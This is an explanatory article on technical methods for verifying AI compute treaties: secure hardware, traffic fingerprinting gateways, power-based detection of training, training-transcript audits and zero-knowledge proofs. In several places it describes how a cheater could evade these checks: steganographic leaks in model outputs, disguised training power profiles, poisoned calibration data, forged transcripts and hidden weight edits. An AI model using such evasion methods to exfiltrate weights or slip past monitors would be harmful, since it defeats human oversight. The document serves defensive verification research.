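The log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each message carried only a running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, it would report the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

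The fingerprints in the second step prevent a developer from stopping just below the cap, saving the half-trained model, and feeding it into a "new" run disguised as training data. An auditor could vouch for a fingerprint by examining samples of the data, but that would expose some of it. A waiting period would be more private, because the auditor would confirm only that the same fingerprint already existed, say, three months earlier. A developer would then need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in steps, but honest developers could not train on recent data without letting somebody look at it.

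If everything works, the verifier learns only a yes or no answer, and the model, code, data and exact total stay hidden. But if the developer later wants to combine the results of two runs, the certificate has to include the detailed log, which shows how many chips took part and how much work each did.

The third step, counting, is the hardest. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the AI chip's own performance counters, scanning the instructions it receives, or estimating the count from its power use. Using the counters again requires trusting the chip, and power use gives only an imprecise estimate. In their more ambitious solution, the developer declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample to see if the answers match. This would need about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip. But with 100,000 AI chips, the full record would grow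 by about a gigabyte every second, so the devices would have to check it in pieces.

The enclosure is also hard to engineer. For verification, it only has to show that somebody opened it. If the device must also stop future violations, the enclosure has to detect an intrusion, for instance by a break in a fine wire mesh, and disable the AI chip before the intruder gets further. It must also let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat, and the openings for air or coolant are possible ways in. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the US standard for this kind of hardware. Nobody had publicly broken those four, but Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could.

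They estimate the work as follows:

| Part of the project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Verified record of operations | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of the rules | 14 person-years or more |

That adds up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts, with an estimated budget of $10 million to $100 million. This is very little compared with the price of the chips. The time needed is a bigger problem. If the device were easy to add to existing hardware, data centres could start using it within two to four years. If manufacturers had to build it into new AI chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when they began: one to four years to change the designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of leading AI work. If they began in December 2026,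 the process would finish between 2030 and 2034.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade. By their estimates, only versions that engineers can add to existing machines could now meet that date, and only if the work is already well under way. Who may change the rules inside the device is a separate question, and at least as important to anyone worried about abuse.

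### Recording everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes routing all traffic between a data centre and the outside world through a Secure Gateway Device, without touching the AI chips. The device would fingerprint the traffic and send the verifier only the fingerprints. The verifier would later pick some fingerprints at random, and the prover would send the corresponding original data to a trusted cluster. That cluster would repeat the computation and check that the result has the same fingerprint. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there was.

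A cheating owner could still hide messages in ordinary traffic, for instance in the timing of data packets or in technical fields that the sender can fill in freely. To prevent this, the device releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields with random numbers. But if one side chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them too. So each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them.

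This design does not require any processor that both sides trust. Each side relies on some of the components and monitors the rest through passive optical splitters, which send part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre. The prover can check that only fingerprints go to the verifier, and the verifier can check whether the prover has altered them. This deals well with the problem of an untrusted manufacturer, because a splitter has no software and no keys to steal.

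Storing the records would be cheap. By the paper's calculations, for 100,000 AI chips running at full capacity, the verifier would keep at most 200 petabytes of fingerprints a year, and the prover 1,260 petabytes of original data. Hard drives for the original data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. More efficient record-keeping could reduce both amounts of data by several orders of magnitude.

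The verifier sees only fingerprints, but customers still lose some privacy because the company has to keep a readable copy of what its models told them for as long as the agreement requires. Plan A's privacy rule, zero data retention, requires the opposite. A foreign inspector would learn nothing about these conversations, but the company's own government would know that a complete archive existed and might demand it.

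The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. A model picks each word partly at random, and rounding can make repeated runs differ slightly, so a cheater has a little freedom to choose words that carry a hidden message. The paper estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable would mostly eliminate this leak, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released some.

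The gateway is also meant to catch the results of secret work as they leave, but it cannot directly detect the work itself. A government could train a forbidden model inside the building and use it there. The government could also try to send the results out by radio or along the power lines, so the verifier would have to guard the building too.

So far the design exists only as a Python simulation, so nobody has tried to defeat a real device. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, and 100,000 chips would produce about 8,000 times that traffic. Speed is probably not the main risk, because commercial equipment already does similar jobs at 100 gigabits a second or more. The paper estimates that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

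### Adding up the computing

Compute accounting works much like a financial audit. The verifier estimates how much computing a data centre did and subtracts what the declared jobs used, and anything left over needs an explanation.

Suppose an owner has a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model for which good measurements exist. Each chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work, so the cluster could do at most about 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. No real workload reaches that, because chips spend time waiting for data. The owner says the chips ran all month at 40% of their top speed, which comes to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. It declares a training run of 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations and inference totalling 1.2 × 10²⁴, which together match the reported total, and the verifier confirms both by repeating parts of them.

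They balance only if the 40% is right. If the owner's engineers were better than they admitted, the declared jobs took less time and the chips were free to do something else:

| Actual utilisation | Room for unreported work in the month |
|---|---|
| 42% | 1.6 × 10²³ operations |
| 45% | 4.0 × 10²³ operations |
| 50% | 8.1 × 10²³ operations |

Even the smallest of these exceeds the 10²³ FLOP of further training that MIRI's draft treaty would allow on an existing model, and the largest is close to the treaty's 10²⁴ limit for any training run. An error of two percentage points is small compared with the range of utilisation that Baker and colleagues report, which runs from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill.

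If the verifier assumed 50% to be safe, an honest owner who managed only 40% would be unable to account for a fifth of its chips' time, and would come under suspicion simply because it was inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar jobs have achieved in practice, and offering technical help to owners who fall short.

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter could reduce reliance on the owner's figure while revealing almost nothing about the content of the work. But the energy per operation varies a lot with the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them, and the voltage it runs at, all of which the owner controls. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which a server with H100 chips peaked at 18% below its rated power, and in which the amount of data processed at each training step significantly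 changed its power use.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much secret computing a perfect power meter could miss. A cheater would run the declared work as energy-efficiently as possible and use the saved energy for hidden work. Using measurements from A100 chips, they found that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because an A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

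That worst case relies on several assumptions in the cheater's favour that real hardware may not meet all at once. But in one tested schedule, a cheater could still hide at least 41% of capacity. The same share of the example cluster's capacity would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than all of the declared work.

If the verifier can also rerun the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions, the most a cheater could hide falls to 5.9% of capacity in the most favourable case, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations a month for the example cluster. A power meter alone is therefore a weak check on the amount of computing, and even with this extra information the verifier could miss a run half the size of the one MIRI's draft prohibits. Compute accounting is better suited to agreements with higher thresholds.

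### What researchers had tested by late 2026

Of the three approaches, only confidential computing was on sale. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four large AI vendors it examined offered it through the interfaces customers use to query models, so users could not check for themselves which model had answered them. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements, a small part of the full design.

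Most of the new experimental results came from sensors. These results are better than the compute-accounting figures might suggest, because detecting whether a chip is training a model at all is easier than measuring how much training it does. Detection alone would be enough for an agreement under which certain data centres may run finished models but not train any.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip at Amodo and recorded 17 models, each during inference and three kinds of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that a classifier trained on such measurements could distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for types of model it had not seen before. Detection of one disguised form of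 training fell to between 48% and 88%, but a second test, which looked for each update to the model, raised it to at least 98%.

Software readings from the chip itself can achieve much the same. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy overall and 43–87% on the hardest disguised jobs. But the prover controls the hardware that produces these readings, while the verifier can own the probe.

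Kimpson's own experiment, published in November 2026, tested a detector that learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else, whereas the classifiers had learned to recognize forbidden work. He recorded more than 23 hours of current from one H200, including training that he disguised in five ways. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

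The weak point is the reference recording, which inspectors would have to make on the prover's own chips. If they leave out a type of permitted work, they will notice because the detector will raise alarms almost constantly. But a prover who secretly trains during the recording can cause the detector to treat training as normal. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration data made the detector miss one disguised training run completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing during the recording, which is the problem the detector was meant to solve. Kimpson also tested only one chip and a small model, and nobody adjusted the disguises in response to the detector.

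A probe on every chip would be expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole building would be enough. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate.

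Only one of the eight disguises they tried, varying the amount of work in each cycle, worked well. In its most effective form, it hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, though the meter still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments, using this disguise also meant that the developer needed 93–267% more computing to get an equally good model, depending on the version.

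A single meter on the incoming power cable is about the least intrusive check anyone has proposed. The verifier would learn roughly when a large training run was under way, which an army might want to hide, but nothing about the model, the data or the users. However, the check relies on detecting a rhythm in power use, and other programs that work in regular cycles can cause false alarms. An innocent owner would then have to show what was really running, perhaps by opening its records. All the power traces in the detection tests came from a mathematical model, so the method has yet to be shown to work in a real data centre.

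## Can a developer prove what was done in a training run?

A power meter may show that a data centre is training a model, but not which model or on what data. If an agreement permits some training, the verifier also has to know how much compute a run used, what data went into it, and whether it produced the model the developer declared. Most proposals for checking this rely on a training transcript, a record of the data, code, settings and saved model states that someone could use to repeat the run. But the developer writes the transcript and could falsify it.

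### Shavit's design

In his 2023 paper, Shavit proposed a way to tie the transcript to what the chips did. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights among many chips, and training keeps changing the weights on each one. Under the proposal, the chip's firmware would pause the chip at random moments and compute a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. It would store the fingerprint where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew when the next one was coming could load a harmless model just beforehand. They can be rare because even at one every ten days on average, a chip would have about a 95% chance of recording at least one fingerprint in a month of training.

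Inspectors would then pick chips at random and visit them or have them shipped to a neutral site. They would confirm the serial number, read the stored fingerprints and look for physical tampering. They need to find only one chip from a forbidden run, so the number of inspections depends on the share of the chips the run used. For an owner of 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit calculated that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within a month of its end. Lowering the limit to the size of GPT-3's training run, about a thirtieth as large, would raise the number of inspections to 24,300 a year.

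The same formula gives a rough figure for the whole world. If the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were 16 million H100s, verifying a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 122,000 chip inspections a year. At Shavit's assumed rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would require about 120 inspectors, fewer than half the number the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty would require ten times as many inspectors.

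Inspectors can learn nothing from a fingerprint alone, so the developer has to supply the weights that match it and the transcript of the training run that produced them. The data, code and settings of a run almost completely determine its millions of weights, so an unrelated run would practically never produce the same set. Inspectors can use a true transcript to work out how much compute the run took and whether its data broke any rules. A developer who refused to provide a transcript would come under suspicion, as in a financial audit.

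The last part of the design is a chip registry that starts at the factory. The random inspections would also check whether the registry is still accurate.

Some of the problems Shavit left open concern the firmware, which would have to identify which part of the memory held the weights and distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until somebody solved the second problem, some chips would need an exemption, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the owner agreed to have monitored.

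The hardest problem was recognising a false transcript. For instance, a developer could claim that the recorded weights were just the random numbers a new run started from, and that no training had happened yet.

### Testing whether the stated data produced the model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this last problem. A government that regularly checked training runs by repeating them in full would need as much compute as all the developers combined. In 2021, other researchers proposed repeating only a few segments of a run, where a segment is the stretch between two saved states of the model, called checkpoints. By 2022, researchers had published attacks that could fool this method. Choi and colleagues kept the partial reruns and added tests that take little enough compute to apply to every segment.

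Under their protocol, the developer fingerprints every item in the data set before training and combines the fingerprints into one number. That number generates both the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Changing one bit of any item changes the entire order. This blocks two known kinds of forgery, in which a developer starts from weights already close to the finished model or designs data that steers the weights towards it. Both require the developer to know the starting weights or the order while choosing the data, and neither exists until the data set is complete.

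The next test relies on a model being slightly better, for a while, at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen. The verifier measures the model's average error on text that the developer held back from training, and subtracts its error on the text from a given segment. This difference should jump at the checkpoint that ends the segment, but there is no jump if the developer invented the checkpoint.

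A verifier can use the same effect to detect that a developer left out some of the data it declared. Suppose 10% of the held-back documents score below a certain level on this measure. The model wasn't trained on any documents the developer skipped either, so about 10% of those should also score below that level. If the developer skipped half the segment, at least 5% of the segment's documents should therefore score below the level. If the verifier finds only 1%, the developer can have skipped no more than about a tenth of the segment.

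Choi and colleagues tested the protocol mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also confirmed the memory effect in published checkpoints of open models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 1 billion weights. The effect was stronger in the larger models, which is encouraging, but it seemed to weaken near the end of training.

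| False transcript | What the verifier would see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs joined together, to hide how the second one began | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data | Caught |
| Invented checkpoints that lead smoothly from one model to another | No memory of the data the model supposedly just saw | Caught |
| Unreported data in one segment (50% more web text, or 5% computer code) | An unusually large change in the weights | Caught by rerunning the segment |
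| Declared data left out of a segment | Too many documents that the model does not remember | Flagged, then confirmed by a rerun |
| A modest amount of unreported data in a few segments | Nothing unusual | Missed |
| Small direct edits to the weights, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour | Nothing unusual | Missed |

Testing 1% of the data in each segment adds about 1.3% to the compute cost of the original run, not counting any reruns.

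Given these results, the protocol suits limits on compute better than bans on particular data. To hide that a run was twice the legal size, a developer has to conceal a large amount of training, which the tests are fairly good at finding. But a developer might succeed in hiding a small collection of documents about biological weapons.

It also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data by attempting tasks, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. This gap was minor in 2023 but is serious now that developers use reinforcement learning heavily to train reasoning models.

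### Later attacks and repairs

In 2025, Baker and colleagues called the random starting weights and data order powerful defences, but noted that experiments had been limited. They also described an attack that the 2023 experiments had not included, in which the developer's code is fraudulent. A program presented as training code could contain the finished weights in its "data" and copy them into the model. A rerun would then match perfectly, because the verifier would be running the same code.

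The memory test might catch this, since copied weights would show no sign of learning from the stated data. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to split their code into standard parts. One part would measure the model's error, another would calculate how to change each weight to reduce it, and a short rule would apply the change. The verifier could replace the second part with its own version and check that the result stayed the same. This would leave few places to hide a copying instruction, though the first part could still contain one.

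A developer might also exaggerate how much computing a run took. It could declare nearly the same job twice, or submit code full of pointless operations that its own chips never carried out. The transcript would describe a real model, but the developer could use the chips for secret work during the extra hours. This matters for compute accounting, which uses the declared jobs to account for the chips' time. Baker and colleagues consider the pointless operations harder to detect than the duplicates.

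All these defences respond to known attacks, and there is no proof that they would stop a new one. Shavit pointed out that the verifier has an advantage because the developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run. The verifier can therefore keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods.

### How many segments to rerun

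Reruns are the most direct test, but they take a lot of computing, so the verifier can repeat only a sample. As with spot checks on a chip registry, a small sample can be enough. If 1% of the segments in a transcript are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). In a run of 100,000 segments, that is 0.3% of the work.

The calculation assumes many false segments, but a developer who joins two runs together needs only one false transition between them. In a transcript with 10,000 segments, 300 random reruns would have a 3% chance of finding it, and raising that to 95% would take 9,500 reruns. The low-compute tests on every segment are therefore important, because they show which segments look suspicious.

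It also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If a forged segment passes nine times out of ten, each check has one chance in a thousand of finding a forgery, and 300 checks would find one about 26% of the time. If forged segments always pass, as they might if the code copies in finished weights, even rerunning the entire transcript would not expose them. A forgery could also pass if it changed the weights by less than the normal difference between two honest runs.

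### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers round numbers after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and rounds 100.8 to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they also split sums among many units working at the same time. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference, explains that the order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests a server is processing together.

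The differences are tiny at first but can grow, because once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an experiment that ran the same models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Each model always chose the most likely next token, so its answers should have been identical across all 12. But accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9%, and reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

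In training, the differences accumulate in the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested reruns of fine-tuning and inference and found that the error grew with the length of the segment. Shorter segments allow a stricter comparison, but the developer must compute fingerprints more often, which slows training.

The verifier therefore has to accept a rerun that is close enough. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the rerun's final weights and the reported ones, and divide it by how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 100 units and the rerun ended two units from the reported checkpoint, the error is about 2%. The verifier would set the allowed error above what honest reruns produce and below what cheating produces. Baker and colleagues judge that in some of the 2023 experiments, random hardware differences were small compared with the signs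 of cheating. But those experiments used a small model on four chips, so the gap might be narrower in a large run.

Whatever limit the verifier chooses, a dishonest developer can do anything that stays below it. During training, the developer could plant a hidden behaviour by making small changes to the weights. For inference, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists hidden messages in the output, undeclared changes to the software, and secret requests that the chips process alongside the declared ones.

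Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this freedom. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate error limit for each operation in the model. A single limit on the final answer would give a cheat more choice about where to interfere. Other researchers make the chips add numbers in a fixed order regardless of how many requests they are handling. One such method slowed matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI models, by about 20%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that tries to avoid most of that slowdown by generating text the fast way, checking it, and going back only where the check finds a mismatch. It works only when both runs use the same chip architecture, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents a system meant to remove that restriction.

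A third approach is to reproduce the rounding errors exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) does this for differences that arise inside Nvidia's chips. Cankaya found that two widely used inference programs already give repeatable results if the verifier knows enough about how the original computation ran, including which requests the server processed together. The exception is code that lets parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. He also wrote software that imitates several types of Nvidia chip, so the verifier would not need to own the same type of chip used in the original computation.

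If this works in large commercial systems, the verifier could use rounding errors as evidence. A company that secretly used different software or added extra requests would get slightly different errors, and the verifier could require every bit to match. That would make it much harder to hide messages in a model's answers, the largest remaining leak in the design for recording a data centre's traffic. However, Cankaya's results are for inference. Training is harder to rerun exactly because thousands of chips may combine their results at every step, and any difference carries over into all later steps.

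### Where the secrets go

All of these tests require the verifier's programs to read the developer's data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues assumed that the verifier could see everything and would keep it confidential, and left secrecy for later work. That assumption might be acceptable between a company and a regulator it trusts, but not between the United States and China.

Shavit proposed a trusted cluster with no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only fingerprints of the transcript. Later, it brings the transcript to the cluster, which confirms that the fingerprints match, reruns some segments, checks the run against the rules and reports whether it passed. Baker and colleagues split responsibility for security between the two sides. The verifier supplies and guards the computers so that the developer cannot rig the result. The developer controls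 all communication with the outside and searches people as they leave so that the verifier cannot take its secrets.

The neutral, mutually verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would work similarly. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent, and the verifier could keep its test questions secret. After the check, the facility would delete the developer's data. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if somebody attacked the building.

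Some questions may be too difficult for a program to answer. In those cases, Harack and colleagues suggest that a human assessor could examine part of the material and send out a single yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. Unlike a computer, the assessor cannot delete what they have learned. Harack and colleagues consider making assessors live in isolation for years afterwards, but think this would be unworkable in most situations.

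A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little about a training set, but a verifier who could ask unlimited narrow questions might gradually work out what was in it. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions, and the developer would need to be able to refuse new ones. The cluster also needs hardware that can reproduce the developer's results, which could be expensive if the developer uses chips that nobody else has. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle make the cluster unnecessary, but they are still far too slow for large training runs.

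For the public, the main risk is that training data can contain personal information. A trusted cluster can keep this information from foreign inspectors, but the developer's own government might demand the stored transcript, just as it might demand an archive of recorded traffic. Harack and colleagues suggest that a national regulator could build a similar facility and let industry and civil society groups verify it. This would answer the police-state objection more directly than protection from a foreign rival does, because people outside the government could confirm that the regulator could not read what it was checking. However, the technology would not force a government to set it up this way.

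A verifier that examines the transcript only after training may discover a violation when the forbidden model already exists. Harack and colleagues describe an alternative in which the facility examines the developer's plan before training and then issues a licence that unlocks the chips. This could prevent violations, but whoever controls the licences could also stop lawful work.

### How close this is to use

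Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years, though they also give a more cautious estimate of five years of serious effort. They think that devices for recording network traffic might take only several months of focused work, and that construction of a neutral data centre could plausibly start immediately. Protecting that data centre from the most capable governments is harder because it involves security problems with no publicly known solution. They consider the feasibility of such a facility a major uncertainty for the whole field.

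The experiments on false transcripts used far less compute than the runs an agreement would cover. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. The EU's threshold is about 1.5 million times higher, and the lower limit in MIRI's draft is about 150,000 times higher. Judging by the Pythia results, the tests may well work better on larger models, but a large run uses many more chips and gives a cheating developer more places to hide something.

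Deterministic training, an important part of proving what was done in a training run, has already worked for frontier models. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's own AI chips. This suggests that large training runs can be made repeatable, at least on that hardware, but the Gemini training did not test whether an outsider could detect a forged transcript.

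Developers could prepare for such a test without waiting for a treaty. Shavit suggested that companies publish fingerprints of the transcripts of their large training runs and help each other check them. This would stop a company from rewriting its records later, but it would not show that the company had trained no other models.

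## Can cryptographic proofs replace the inspector?

Rerunning parts of a training transcript requires a computer that both sides trust with the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that requirement. The developer would do the heavy computation on its own machines and give the verifier a proof, which the verifier could check on an ordinary computer without seeing the model. In 2026 such proofs became practical for single answers from a large model, but they are still far from practical for training.

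### How a multiplication becomes a proof

For example, an artificial neuron might have a single weight of 3. It multiplies a public input of 5 by this weight and passes the output, 15, to the next layer. The developer wants to prove that the multiplication is correct without revealing the weight or the output.

1. The developer commits to the weight and the output by publishing fingerprints of them, with random numbers mixed in so that nobody can guess the values.
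2. Both sides write the computation as an equation, called a constraint: weight × input − output = 0.
3. The developer produces a proof that the committed numbers satisfy the constraint.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the fingerprints.

A large model has billions of constraints, too many to check one at a time, so the verifier multiplies the left side of each constraint by its own random number and asks for the total. If every constraint holds, the total is zero. If the developer had committed to an output of 16, one left side would be −1 and the total would almost certainly not be zero, because the developer had to commit before learning the random numbers. A procedure called sumcheck lets the verifier confirm the total without adding it up. In practice, the random numbers come from a fingerprint of everything the developer has committed to, so the proof is a single file that anyone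 can check later. A zero-knowledge version also masks the numbers in the file so they reveal nothing about the weights.

The arithmetic wraps round at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock. If it wrapped at 31, outputs of 15 and 46 would look the same, so the developer must also prove that each value lies within an allowed range. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that wraps at about 2 billion. Sums inside a large model can reach half that, so the system has to prove throughout that values stay within range.

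Rounding causes a more practical problem. These proofs need exact whole numbers, while AI chips normally use rounded decimals whose last digits can vary. Most systems therefore convert the model to a whole-number version, and the company has to serve that version to its customers. Solberg's conversion of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, predicted the same next token as the original at 86% of positions in a sample of text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original.

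### Proving one answer

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. The following month, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reported that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds in a test to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights.

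Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published in November, presents a much faster system called FlashProve. The company commits to a model once and then proves that each response came from it. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only previous system to do this for Maverick needed 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens.

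Solberg's system came out in the same month. It handles smaller models but proves more about each reply.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion weights |
| Proving time on one chip | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Main memory needed | About 290 GB | At most 188 GB |
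| Checking time | 17–21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Computing compared with ordinary inference | 72–94 times as much | 41–50 times as much |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The FlashProve figures for memory, checking and computing come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The two systems ran on different chips, and ordinary inference was measured differently for each, so the multiples are only roughly comparable.

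By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. According to Solberg, it does not check the random choices a model makes when it writes, so a cheater could still hide messages in them. It also accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. Sable checks both the random choices and the stopping point, but its proofs leak information about the model, and roughly 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

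A less demanding approach is to prove only a random sample of the computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, does this for models running in their normal rounded arithmetic. At the default setting, a company could skip almost half the computation on every response without being caught. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work to produce. The default is good enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but a government cheating on a treaty could stay just below the limit.

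In Song's design, whoever checks a proof needs the request and the visible reply, so a regulator would have to read ordinary conversations to check them. Users could instead check their own conversations without anyone else seeing what they had asked. This would take about 20 seconds of computing per conversation with a system as fast as FlashProve. But their checks would cover only the models that serve the public, not what a company runs internally.

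### Proving a test score

Systems that prove claims about a model's overall behaviour have mostly handled tiny networks. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang list an earlier system that proved evaluation results for networks of up to 250,000 weights. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes proofs that a network has a guaranteed property, which is harder to prove than a count of right and wrong answers. The proof took 45 seconds for a network with three layers of 20 neurons.

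For a large model, the simplest method is to prove every answer separately and let the verifier count the correct ones. MMLU suits FlashProve because each answer is a single token. The exam has 14,042 questions, and a prompt averages about 700 tokens. If every question fits into FlashProve's 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove the whole exam in about 36 hours, using the same 290 GB of memory that a single answer needs. Checking the proofs would take about three and a half hours on one 24-thread computer if each thread checked a different proof. The parties to a treaty could afford this. Tests where a model works on a task for hours would need far more tokens, and a proof could not show that the websites and programs the model used had returned true information.

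The proof protects the developer's secrets but not the verifier's, because the developer has to run the model on the verifier's questions and therefore sees them. If the developer commits to a model before seeing the questions, it can't train that model to pass, but the verifier could not safely reuse the questions for the next model. If the questions contain dangerous knowledge, a trusted cluster or confidential computing would be a better choice.

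A proof of which model is running could also let an auditor check whether a company is still serving the version that outsiders evaluated, and so whether the old test results still apply. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as feasible with current methods.

### Proving a training run

Training is harder to prove because it is a long chain of steps, each of which changes the weights that the next one uses. Kaizen, a 2024 system, made it easier to combine the proofs of many steps into one. More recent results cover either a limited kind of training or only its outcome.

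*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proofs for a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In its less demanding configuration, proving each step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds and 23.6 GB of memory, so proving 10,000 steps would take almost two days. The verifier could check the combined proof for all 10,000 steps in 0.13 seconds. VeriLoRA, a similar system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, needed about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights.

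*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a certificate for a finished model, but the certificate does not prove every training step. For a model with 13 billion weights, answering a 512-token challenge took 131 seconds, and committing to the weights took about another half hour.

Nobody has published a proof of a complete large training run, but the cost of FlashProve gives an idea of how far away one is:

1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,384 H100s, according to figures that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that takes about 67 days.
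2. FlashProve needs 72–94 times as much chip time as ordinary inference. Assume that an operation in training costs as much to prove as one in inference.
3. The same 16,384 chips would then need 13 to 17 years to prove the run. Keeping pace with the training would take 1.2 to 1.5 million H100s, or 7–10% of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

Published cost estimates for such a run are $60 million to $120 million, so the proof would cost roughly $4 billion to $11 billion. Baker and colleagues had cited a much higher estimate in 2025, that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. At that rate, the same chips would have needed about 92,000 years to produce the proof.

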